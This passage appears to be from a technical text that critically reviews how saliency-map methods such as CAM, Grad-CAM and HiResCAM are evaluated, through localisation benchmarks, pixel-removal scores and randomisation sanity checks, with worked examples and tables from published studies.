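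Choe and colleagues found this problem throughout research on weakly supervised object localisation, which trains networks on class labels alone and then uses them to locate objects. CAM tends to highlight only an object's most distinctive part, and later methods tried to highlight more of the object, for instance by hiding parts of the training images. Papers reported steady gains, with top-1 localisation accuracy rising from 43.6% for CAM to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on the bird photographs of CUB-200.

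Researchers chose their thresholds in different ways. The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), lists fixed values of 0.2 and 0.15, a grid search, and published code whose thresholds Choe and colleagues could not determine. Some teams had also used annotated test images to choose other settings, although the task is supposed to be done without such annotations.

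To remove these differences, Choe and colleagues scored each method at its own best threshold and gave every method the correct class, so that classification errors did not affect the scores. They tested CAM and five later methods on three networks and three image collections. For each combination, they tried 30 random settings and chose among them using the same small set of annotated images. This took about 9,000 hours of GPU time. The table gives averages over the three networks. For ImageNet and CUB, it reports the percentage of images with a box overlap of at least 0.5. For OpenImages, which has masks, it reports the average precision with which pixels are assigned to the object.

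| Method | ImageNet | CUB-200 | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round blob in the centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best later method | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on the annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

Among the later methods, one scored highest on CUB and another on the other two collections, and none beat CAM by more than 0.2 points overall. In one example, CAM's heat peaked on a duck's face and two later methods spread it over the body, but the best achievable overlap hardly changed. The conference paper calls the field's progress illusory, while the journal version says only that the gains may be overestimated.

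The first and last rows are useful comparisons for CAM. A centred blob, which involves no learning, matches more than half of the ImageNet boxes. Choe and colleagues also trained a simple network on the annotated images, using only 5 to 10 per class, instead of using those images to choose settings. This network beat every method based on class labels. On CUB, two-thirds of the randomly chosen settings did worse than the centred blob. Choe and colleagues suspect this is because every CUB image shows a bird, so a network can classify the images from small parts without needing the whole outline.

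Scoring a map at its best threshold requires annotations to find that threshold. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) selected the model using class labels and the threshold using only the image, and localisation became significantly worse. Using automatically generated boxes brought it back to a level comparable to that with annotated boxes. A published score at the best threshold therefore shows how well the map could localise objects, and a user without annotated boxes should expect worse localisation.

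In the Grad-CAM++ comparison, Grad-CAM++ scores 0.10 higher than Grad-CAM at a threshold of 0.25 and 0.12 higher at 0.5. If each method uses the best of the three thresholds, Grad-CAM++ scores 0.38 and Grad-CAM 0.33, which reduces the difference to 0.05. Three thresholds are too few to show the best score each method could reach.

### Radiologists' outlines

In medicine, experts rather than crowd workers draw the reference regions. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of disease. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the study covered seven saliency methods and ten common conditions, such as lung lesions and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). It scored the heatmaps by their overlap with the outlines and by a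 hit rate, which works like the pointing game. It also scored radiologists' marks in the same way, as a human benchmark. The benchmark is important because experts disagree about where a disease ends, so a perfect score is unrealistic.

Grad-CAM generally did better than the other six methods, but all seven fell significantly short of the radiologists. Saporta and colleagues found that the gap between Grad-CAM and the human benchmark was largest for diseases that were small or had complicated shapes, and that Grad-CAM localised better when the model was more confident. They conclude that researchers must address the limitations of saliency methods before medicine can rely on them. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023) summarises an earlier chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, which applied eight methods to pneumonia and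 pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and also called for more scrutiny.

For a doctor who wants to know where the disease is, the conclusion holds whatever causes the gap. It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the maps themselves. Coarse resolution explains part of it for small lesions. If a network reduces a 224-by-224-pixel image to a 7-by-7 grid, each cell covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. A 16-by-16-pixel nodule covers 256, so a map that marked only the correct cell would have an overlap of just 0.25. The map would have this limitation even if the network had relied on the nodule alone.

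The link with confidence suggests that the model is also responsible. A network that barely recognises a disease may have found little of it, in which case no faithful map could fill the radiologist's outline. But the correlation does not prove this, because large, obvious lesions could make the network more confident and, independently, be easier for a coarse map to cover.

*MedicalPatchNet* (2026), which proposes a patch-by-patch chest X-ray classifier, argues that overlap and hit rate alone are inadequate for comparing explanations. In cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), for example, radiologists often outline the whole heart, whereas saliency methods typically highlight only the edges most useful to the model. Both are reasonable, since the position of the edges shows the heart's size, but the map scores lower because it omits the middle.

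*MedicalPatchNet* also describes a thought experiment about a network that looks for fractures. One explanation highlights the bones, and another highlights the laterality markers, the letters that label the left and right sides of the body. A radiologist would find the first more convincing, but if the network relied on the markers, the second would be correct and more useful to a hospital.

### What one can infer from a score

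A score well above that of a centred guess shows that the map is useful for finding objects. If the images contain several classes, it also shows that the map depends on the class in the right way. Even then, the network may be relying on a shortcut, because a shortcut can lie on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on search-engine pictures to tell doctors from nurses; 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses. Any box round the person would contain the face, so these maps could score perfectly in both kinds of pointing. They were useful because someone checked which part of the person they highlighted. After the team balanced the training pictures, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%.

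A low score may mean that the map is wrong, or that the network used the background or a small part of the object. The grid or the threshold may also have lowered the score. Changing the image can help distinguish these explanations, as it did for the copyright tag on the horse pictures. If covering the suspected cue changes the class score and covering the object does not, the map correctly left out the object.

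If two methods use the same network and images, the network can't explain a difference in their scores. But a higher score doesn't show that a map is more faithful to the network's calculation. On Draelos and Carin's networks, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the objects better than HiResCAM's but represented the calculation less accurately.

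## Scoring maps by removing or keeping pixels

A removal score tests a saliency map by checking how the network's output changes when pixels are removed. If the map marks the evidence the network used, deleting the marked pixels should lower the class score, and keeping only those pixels should preserve it. The test doesn't need annotated boxes, so a map can score well for marking the water under a boat if the classifier relied on the water.

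Deleting and keeping can give different results. In the earlier example where either of two channels was enough, deleting one left the score unchanged, yet keeping only that channel could also preserve the full score. Most removal scores also track the softmax probability, which papers call confidence, so blacking out a dog can raise the confidence in "cat".

### Agreement with occlusion maps

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing each map with an occlusion map, which they made by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how the class score changed. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the regions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are the averages over 2,510 images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation set:

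| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all the existing methods. Grad-CAM did better than guided backpropagation, but its score of 0.254 is still weak agreement. CAM's lower score is hard to interpret because, on a network with global average pooling, CAM and Grad-CAM rank positions identically before the final ReLU. The difference probably comes from that ReLU or from the modified network that CAM requires.

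Misplaced heat can raise a map's rank correlation. In the small network, blanking the top left lowers the cat score by 12, blanking the bottom right changes nothing, blanking the bottom left raises the score by 1, and blanking the top right raises it by 3. The rank correlation with these effects is 0.95 for the finished Grad-CAM map and only 0.77 for the finished HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM's is higher because its false heat at the bottom right happens to rank that position above the two that count against "cat", while HiResCAM's final ReLU leaves all three tied at zero.

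### Average drop and its relatives

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced three measures based on keeping pixels. They multiply each pixel of the image by the heatmap's value at that point, which leaves the hot regions visible and darkens the rest. For image i, let Y_i be the network's confidence in its predicted class on the full image, and let O_i be its confidence in the same class on the darkened image.

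- Average drop is the mean of max(0, Y_i − O_i)/Y_i, as a percentage. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%, and a rise counts as zero.
- Increase in confidence is the percentage of images for which O_i is greater than Y_i.
- Win rate is the percentage of images on which one method's confidence falls less than the other's.

If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4 on one image and rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on another, the average drop is 25% and the increase in confidence is 50%.

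Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on VGG-16. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ | ImageNet, Grad-CAM | VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ | VOC 2007, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 36.84 | 46.56 | 19.53 | 28.54 |
| Increase in confidence | 17.05 | 13.42 | 18.96 | 21.43 |
| Win rate | 70.72 | 29.28 | 61.47 | 39.44 |

Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM on all three measures on ImageNet, but on VOC 2007 Grad-CAM raised the confidence on more images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not discuss this exception and say the VOC results again support the superiority of Grad-CAM++. The two VOC win rates add up to 100.91%, which is impossible if each image has at most one winner, so the team may have counted ties for both methods or misprinted a figure.

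A broader map leaves more of the picture visible, which can lower the average drop even if the map doesn't highlight better regions. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with six networks. On ResNet-50, the average drop was 12.82% for Grad-CAM++ and 32.99% for Grad-CAM. But the average heat was also higher in the Grad-CAM++ maps, at 44% of the maximum, compared with 22% for Grad-CAM.

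Faint maps may also explain an extreme result on video. On 3,000 sports clips, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found an average drop in confidence of 59.79% for Grad-CAM++ and 95.26% for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM maps had probably darkened nearly everything, since so little confidence remained.

The difference between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ varies widely from paper to paper. *Abs-CAM* (2022) reports average drops of 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 40.8% for Grad-CAM++, while *Cluster-CAM* reports 17.94% and 18.44%, which puts Grad-CAM slightly ahead. Poppi and colleagues report 66.42% and 32.88% for VGG-16, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the same type of network and the same ImageNet validation set. Differences in trained weights, preprocessing and the rescaling of the maps could all contribute. Lerma and Lucas also found that some software labelled Grad-CAM already discards negative slopes,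 which could explain the near ties.

### A map that marks everything

Poppi and colleagues exposed the weakness of average drop with a method they call Fake-CAM. Its map is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0. The map ignores both the network and the class, and multiplying an image by it blackens a single corner pixel. These are the results on ResNet-50, in per cent, including a combined score called ADCC:

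| Method | Average drop | Increase in confidence | Average heat | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 22.24 | 75.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.82 | 40.63 | 43.99 | 75.86 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 42.05 | 78.14 |

Fake-CAM has a nearly perfect average drop because the network receives nearly the whole image. Its increase in confidence is high because blackening one pixel changes the confidence slightly, about as often upwards as downwards, and even the smallest rise counts as a success. In Poppi and colleagues' results, Fake-CAM beats the real methods on average drop for all six networks, but Score-CAM has a higher increase in confidence on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. They nevertheless say that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both measures for all six.

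ADCC is their remedy. It combines average drop with two other quantities, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Complexity is the average heat in the map. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, which the same method produces from the darkened image. ADCC is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)).

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any of its parts is low. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so 1 − complexity is almost 0, and so is its ADCC. The penalty for broad maps also changes the comparison between the real methods. Grad-CAM++ had a much lower average drop than Grad-CAM on all six networks, but Grad-CAM had the higher ADCC on three of them. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ still had the higher ADCC, at 75.65% against Grad-CAM's 53.52%.

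The complexity penalty assumes that the evidence covers a small part of the image. If a classifier recognises a beach from the whole scene, a faithful map has to be broad, which lowers its ADCC score. Coherency measures whether a method produces a similar map when it is rerun on the image masked by its first map, and Fake-CAM scores 100% on it.

An uninformative map can also score well on ADCC. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, built HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map halves its brightness, which many networks tolerate. HalfCAM's coherency is 1 and its complexity is 0.5, so if confidence didn't drop, its ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, almost the same as Grad-CAM's score on ResNet-50. Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images with four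 networks and found that its average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

Average gain is another remedy, which *JAFAR* (2025) reports alongside ADCC. It measures how much the confidence rises on the darkened image, not just how often. Zhang and colleagues prefer it in *SL-CBM* because it detects Fake-CAM. In one of their comparisons, an earlier model's Grad-CAM concept maps had an average drop of 0.62% and an increase in confidence of 46.73%, much like Fake-CAM. The average gain of these maps was only 0.67%, so the frequent rises were tiny. SL-CBM's own maps raised the confidence about as often (47.87%) but had an average gain of 13.36%.

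However, a map scores well on average gain by making the network more confident than it was on the full image, for example by hiding a second animal. A map that kept exactly the evidence the network used and left its confidence unchanged would have zero gain.

Cai also reports average drop in deletion, which feeds the network only what the heatmap leaves out and counts a large drop in confidence as good. If the remaining image is the original multiplied by one minus the map, Fake-CAM still scores well, because only one corner pixel remains on a black background. HalfCAM would score poorly, because it leaves the same half-bright image whether the highlighted part is kept or removed. Cai calls for better measures because Fake-CAM can score almost perfectly on average drop, increase in confidence and coherency.

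### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores that depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so halving every value in the map changes neither score. Deletion removes the highest-valued pixels first and records the model's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, and a low area is good because it means the confidence fell early. Insertion starts from an image without detail and restores the highest-valued pixels first, so a high area is good.

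Both scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the classifier may label an oval region on a plain background as a balloon, whatever the oval contains. For insertion they therefore start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

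*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion in that study starts from a black image. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. Changing the resolution of a method's maps can therefore improve one score and worsen the other.

Fake-CAM, a useful baseline, gives all but one pixel the same value, so the software must delete or insert the tied pixels in an arbitrary order. Poppi and colleagues found that deletion correctly ranked Fake-CAM far below the real methods. But on VGG-16, Fake-CAM's insertion score (35.70%) was well above Grad-CAM's (19.56%) and almost as high as Grad-CAM++'s (36.60%). Grad-CAM did better than Fake-CAM on the other five networks.

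A method can also target these scores directly. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) presents an adversarial analysis based on a method called SHAPE. On a picture of a rooster, SHAPE's deletion area was about 77% lower than Grad-CAM's and its insertion area almost 50% higher, so it scored better on both.

### What the order of the pixels leaves out

The small network shows a more basic limit. Before the final ReLU, the Grad-CAM values for "cat" are [3, −1.5; −0.5, 1.5] and the HiResCAM values are [12, −3; −1, 0]. Both put the positions in the same order, so deleting them one at a time has the same effect:

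| Position deleted | Cat score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Top left | −4 |
| Bottom right | −4 |
| Bottom left | −3 |
| Top right | 0 |

The two methods therefore get the same deletion score, although Grad-CAM gives the bottom-right position half of the maximum heat and HiResCAM correctly gives it none. The third row shows that this position has no effect, but the area under the curve does not reflect how much heat it had.

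Scoring a map by keeping positions also fails to detect the error. Multiplying the activations by the finished Grad-CAM map, rescaled to [1, 0; 0, 0.5], gives a cat score of 12. The rescaled HiResCAM map, [1, 0; 0, 0], gives the same score, because the extra activation that Grad-CAM keeps at the bottom right has no effect on it. To detect the false heat, a test has to compare the amount of heat at a position with that position's effect on the score, or check for heat where the experimenter knows there should be none.

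### Altered images and what the network learned

The main objection to removal scores is that they test the network on images unlike any it was trained on. If the confidence falls after a test blacks out a bird's wing, the network may have been relying on the wing, or the blacked-out area itself may have lowered the confidence. Comparing methods on the same network does not remove this problem, because the blacked-out areas differ in shape from one method to another. A map that scatters its heat over single pixels creates far more artificial edges than one with a compact patch, and those edges alone can lower the confidence.

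Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as an answer, in a test known as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps.

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen share of the hottest pixels in each image.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with the holes, so a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held useful information. A larger drop indicates a better map. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several saliency methods scored close to a random ranking of the pixels on this test.

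Retraining takes a lot of compute, because each combination of method and share of pixels requires another network. Testing seven methods at five shares takes 35 training runs. Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag, and the map correctly marks the tag. Once ROAR removes the tags, the new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves and stay just as accurate. ROAR would then give the faithful map a poor score, because it measures how much information about the label remains in the images, not which part of that information the original network used.

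The holes can also reveal the class. If a method marks the ears of every cat, removing them leaves two triangular holes, and the new network can learn that two triangles mean "cat". Its accuracy then stays high even though the ears are gone. This can happen with any fill-in that makes the holes easy to see.

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", avoids retraining and makes the removed regions less visible. Domeniconi and colleagues explain that it uses noisy linear imputation, which blends each removed region with its surroundings. ROAD removes pixels in two orders, the most relevant first and the least relevant first. Its score is the average difference in confidence between the two:

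(1/|K|) Σ_k (confidence after removing the least relevant share k − confidence after removing the most relevant share k),

where K is the set of shares that the experimenter tests. Domeniconi and colleagues use 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the confidence is 0.9, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.5 when the least relevant pixels go first, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 when the most relevant go first, the differences are 0.4, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.45, and the score is 0.5.

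In their experiment, ROAD gave low scores to HalfCAM, to a map of random values and to a map of ones with a single zero, and high scores to the real methods. This is a clear improvement over average drop and ADCC. Average drop also had the weakest correlation with map quality on two collections of synthetic images with known answers.

ROAD still depends only on the order of the pixels, so it would not distinguish Grad-CAM from HiResCAM on the small network. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore propose ARCC, which replaces average drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula. The coherency and complexity terms make ARCC sensitive to the amount of heat in a map, but ARCC also keeps ADCC's assumption that good maps are small.

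However, a region blended into its surroundings may still contain some of the evidence, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blur for deletion. In Jia and colleagues' wafer test, replacing zeros with blur reversed the ranking of their networks.

A simpler compromise is to fill the removed patches with the median pixel value of the training set, as Kibria and Lafond (2026) do in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*. They delete patches in both orders to compare two ways of training a bird classifier, rather than two saliency methods. Their networks trained with captions were more sensitive to the loss of the hottest regions. Such a difference may come from the evidence the networks use, how faithfully the maps show that evidence, or how the networks react to blank patches.

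### How the settings changed the result for breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues tested several of these choices on the transformer for breast MRI scans described earlier. They deleted patches in order of heat, either by replacing them with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan, or by blocking them inside the attention calculation. The black and white values lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

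| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When deleted patches were replaced with black, deleting them in random order scored about as well as using any method's map, so a researcher who used only that setting might conclude that none of the maps was informative. Random deletion also lowered the network's confidence quickly, which suggests that the black patches themselves disrupted the network. The difference between Grad-CAM and the random order was 0.008 with black patches and 0.176 when attention to the deleted patches was blocked instead.

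Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were always the best two methods, but their order depended on the fill-in. Poolpol and colleagues recommend blocked attention because it removes a patch from the calculation entirely. Filling patches with the lowest intensity separated Grad-CAM from the random order almost as well, by 0.153, so a fixed fill-in can be more informative than black was here.

The choice of test also affected the ranking. Grad-SAM scored slightly better than HiResCAM over the whole deletion curve, but HiResCAM did better over the first 30% of the deletions (0.133 against 0.142) and on insertion (0.583 against 0.525). Many of the smaller differences are uncertain because the test set was small.

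The largest reversal came from the treatment of classes. Attention rollout produces one map for the whole image, while Grad-CAM produces a map for the class whose confidence the test tracks. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes. With blocked attention, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's 0.413. They infer that part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage comes from its maps being class-specific. However, the averaged version also replaced the final ReLU with absolute gradients, which may account for some of the difference.

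Poolpol and colleagues note that the result can also depend on the size of the deleted regions and on whether the predicted or the correct class is used, but they did not vary either setting. The choice of class could matter a good deal for this network, which predicted the wrong class for 43% of the test samples. The two choices would track different probabilities on those samples.

### Removal scores for comparisons between classes

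An ordinary deletion curve follows a single class, so it cannot test whether a map shows why the network preferred one class to another. Finer-CAM, for instance, scored almost the same as Grad-CAM on ordinary deletion. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes four scores for comparisons between classes and for groups of related classes. Each score is the area under a curve of probabilities, measured as the hottest 10% to 90% of the pixels are blackened in steps of 10%.

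- CCS tests a map of what favours class B over class A. It uses the probability of A minus that of B after the deletion, since removing B's advantages should leave A ahead.
- CGC tests a map of what separates one class from the rest of its group, such as a sports car from other cars. It averages the fall in the class's probability and the mean rise in the others'.
- PGS tests a map for a whole group, such as "car", and uses the mean fall in probability over its classes.
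- CGS compares two groups, such as cars and trucks. It averages the mean fall in the first group and the mean rise in the second.

For example, if deleting a region lowers the "sports car" score from 0.7 to 0.3 and raises the scores of the other car classes by 0.05 on average, CGC at that step is (0.4 + 0.05)/2 = 0.225.

Elisha and colleagues designed these scores to replace earlier ones such as CAUC, which multiplies probabilities, and CDROP, which builds on CAUC. They object that CAUC can be low simply because the rival class started with a low probability. CAUC also relies on a threshold that assumes the map has many zeros, but transformer maps often have few.

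They tested ten methods on four networks, using versions of Grad-CAM and other methods adapted to each type of question. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, CCS was 25.07 for iterated integrated attributions (IIA), 22.64 for Grad-CAM, 22.10 for Score-CAM and 13.48 for integrated gradients. IIA, which combines gradients from several layers, led on all four new scores. Three of its developers also helped create the new scores.

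On CDROP, IIA ranked third for ResNet-50, behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, because IIA's maps look focused and do well on the new scores. That reasoning is circular unless there is independent evidence that IIA's maps are more faithful.

CCS also has a weakness: it uses only the difference that remains after the deletion, while the other three scores measure changes from the full image. If A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.05, the difference is already 0.85. A map that marked an irrelevant patch of sky would leave it close to 0.85 in the early steps and score well without finding anything that favours B.

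At least one published PGS value is higher than the formula allows. Elisha and colleagues formed groups from categories with at least five subordinate classes. If a group contains five of the network's classes, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the mean fall cannot exceed 0.2, or 20%. The reported value for IIA on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is 46.17, so the calculation must use a scaling or a definition of groups that the formula does not show. Elisha and colleagues infer from the higher PGS and CGS values that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but this does not follow if the scores are on different scales.

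## Tests in which the right answer is known

When deleting pixels lowers a class score, the cause may be the missing evidence or the damage to the image, and the experimenter has to work out which. Other tests avoid this problem by establishing something about the correct map in advance. A randomisation test replaces what the network learned with random numbers, so a map of what it learned should change too. Tests with planted evidence go further, because the experimenter controls which parts of an image the network can use and then checks whether the heat falls there. The network that could not use the bottom of its images was tested in this way, and Grad-CAM still placed heat there.

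### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two randomisation tests. The weight test compares a method's maps for a trained network and for a network of the same design that has random weights. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the output layer first, then works back towards the input until no trained weights remain. Another version randomises each layer separately while the others keep their trained weights.

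Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade in 17 stages on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

The label test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. The second network is trained until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of the first. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, not on photographs.

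"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. On Inception v3, the maps from the last two methods hardly changed as the weights were randomised layer by layer. Training on shuffled labels changed the guided backpropagation map, but most of the digit still had positive values, so a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation. Grad-CAM's maps broke up into more separate patches after the same training.

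These failures agree with Nie and colleagues' theorem on guided backpropagation, which also supplies the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM.

Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and then to the same network with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not tell from such a map whether the network had learned anything about bones.

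### What counts as a similar map

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using four measures. Two were rank correlations, one on the signed values and one on the absolute values. The others were the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and a correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps. As a check, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

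The result of a randomisation test can depend on whether the signs of the saliency values are kept. Suppose four pixels in a map have the values 4, −3, 2 and −1, and after randomisation they have −4, −3, 2 and 1. The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values but −0.2 for the signed ones. Something similar happened with integrated gradients and gradient × input, which both multiply the image's pixel values by a form of gradient. After several blocks of weights had been randomised, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, which came from the image itself, and the absolute values stayed correlated. The signs came from the network, and the signed correlation fell to zero almost at once.

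Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM was among the highest of all the methods, next to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. For two patches A and B, the index is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both patches are completely flat, the variances and covariance are zero, so the second factor is 1 and only the means matter. Two blank patches score a perfect 1.

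Inception v3's last feature maps are 8 by 8 for an image 299 pixels wide, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM over patches 5 pixels wide, and much of an enlarged Grad-CAM map is nearly flat at that scale. Grad-CAM's high SSIM may therefore reflect smoothness rather than insensitivity to the weights. Either way, SSIM alone would not have separated Grad-CAM from the methods that failed.

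### When the task gives the answer away

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the maps for a trained network and a random one can look alike because the correct answer is the same for both. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on a blank background. Both networks can respond only to the digit, so similar maps reveal little about the saliency method. An ImageNet photograph with one centred object has a milder form of the same problem.

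Yona and Greenfeld put this in causal terms. The task determines what the network learns, but it also determines which images the experimenter uses for the maps, so it confounds the comparison. Their correction averages over tasks that could have included the same image x:

Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) Pr(T = t | X = x).

S is the saliency map, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability of task t given the image. A large difference on one plausible task can be enough to show that the map depends on the network.

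They then built tasks in which the relevant region was not simply the whole object:

- They erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit.
- They paired small ImageNet pictures from two groups of five classes and trained a network to name only the picture from the first group, such as the espresso in a pair with a baboon.

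Guided backpropagation passed the test. In the examples shown, its map for the espresso network highlighted the espresso, while its maps for a random network and for one without the extra training highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient produced the same pattern. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer either method.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but weaker evidence that it is useful. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without measuring similarity, and they tested only two methods. The espresso task also does not require class discrimination. The network learned to ignore baboons altogether, so they did not use guided backpropagation to produce both an espresso map and a baboon map from the same network. When Nie and colleagues compared maps for two classes, the ones from guided backpropagation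 differed little.

### Noise, and what random layers leave in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the network's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

Such a ranking unfairly favours noise. A map of random noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map, so the second factor of SSIM becomes C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). For maps on a scale from 0 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009, so this factor would be about 0.04 for two patches with variances of 0.01. Because low similarity counts as success, random noise does almost as well as possible. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave partly like noise, which helps the plain gradient.

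A clean map, by contrast, may correctly stay partly the same. The cascade starts at the output, so the early layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lawn, no later layer can use the lawn, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map leaves it blank in both cases.

Binder and colleagues also show that strong activations tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. With random weights, the chance that the weak group makes the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%. A map would therefore tend to highlight the same strongly active regions before and after randomisation.

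Randomising the last layer's weights in the small network leaves the feature maps A1 = [4, 0; 0, 2] and A2 = [0, 3; 1, 0] unchanged and alters only Grad-CAM's channel weights. A quarter of the time, A1 gets a positive weight and A2 a negative one, and the rescaled map is then [1, 0; 0, 0.5], the same as the original map for "cat". This match would be very unlikely with hundreds of overlapping channels, but a position where every channel is inactive would still get no heat, whatever the weights.

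Randomising a layer of a ResNet may not completely change even the network's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, because the network's shortcut connections carried the signal past the random layer. In that case, a large change in the saliency map would have been misleading.

They conclude that the result should count only as a pass or a fail. In the abstract of the version published in 2023, they warn a little more mildly that randomisation testing "can be overinterpreted" as a primary criterion for choosing methods. Guided backpropagation still seems to fail under this reading, because its maps for Inception v3 barely changed even at the end of the cascade, when no trained layer remained to explain the similarity.

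### Revised tests

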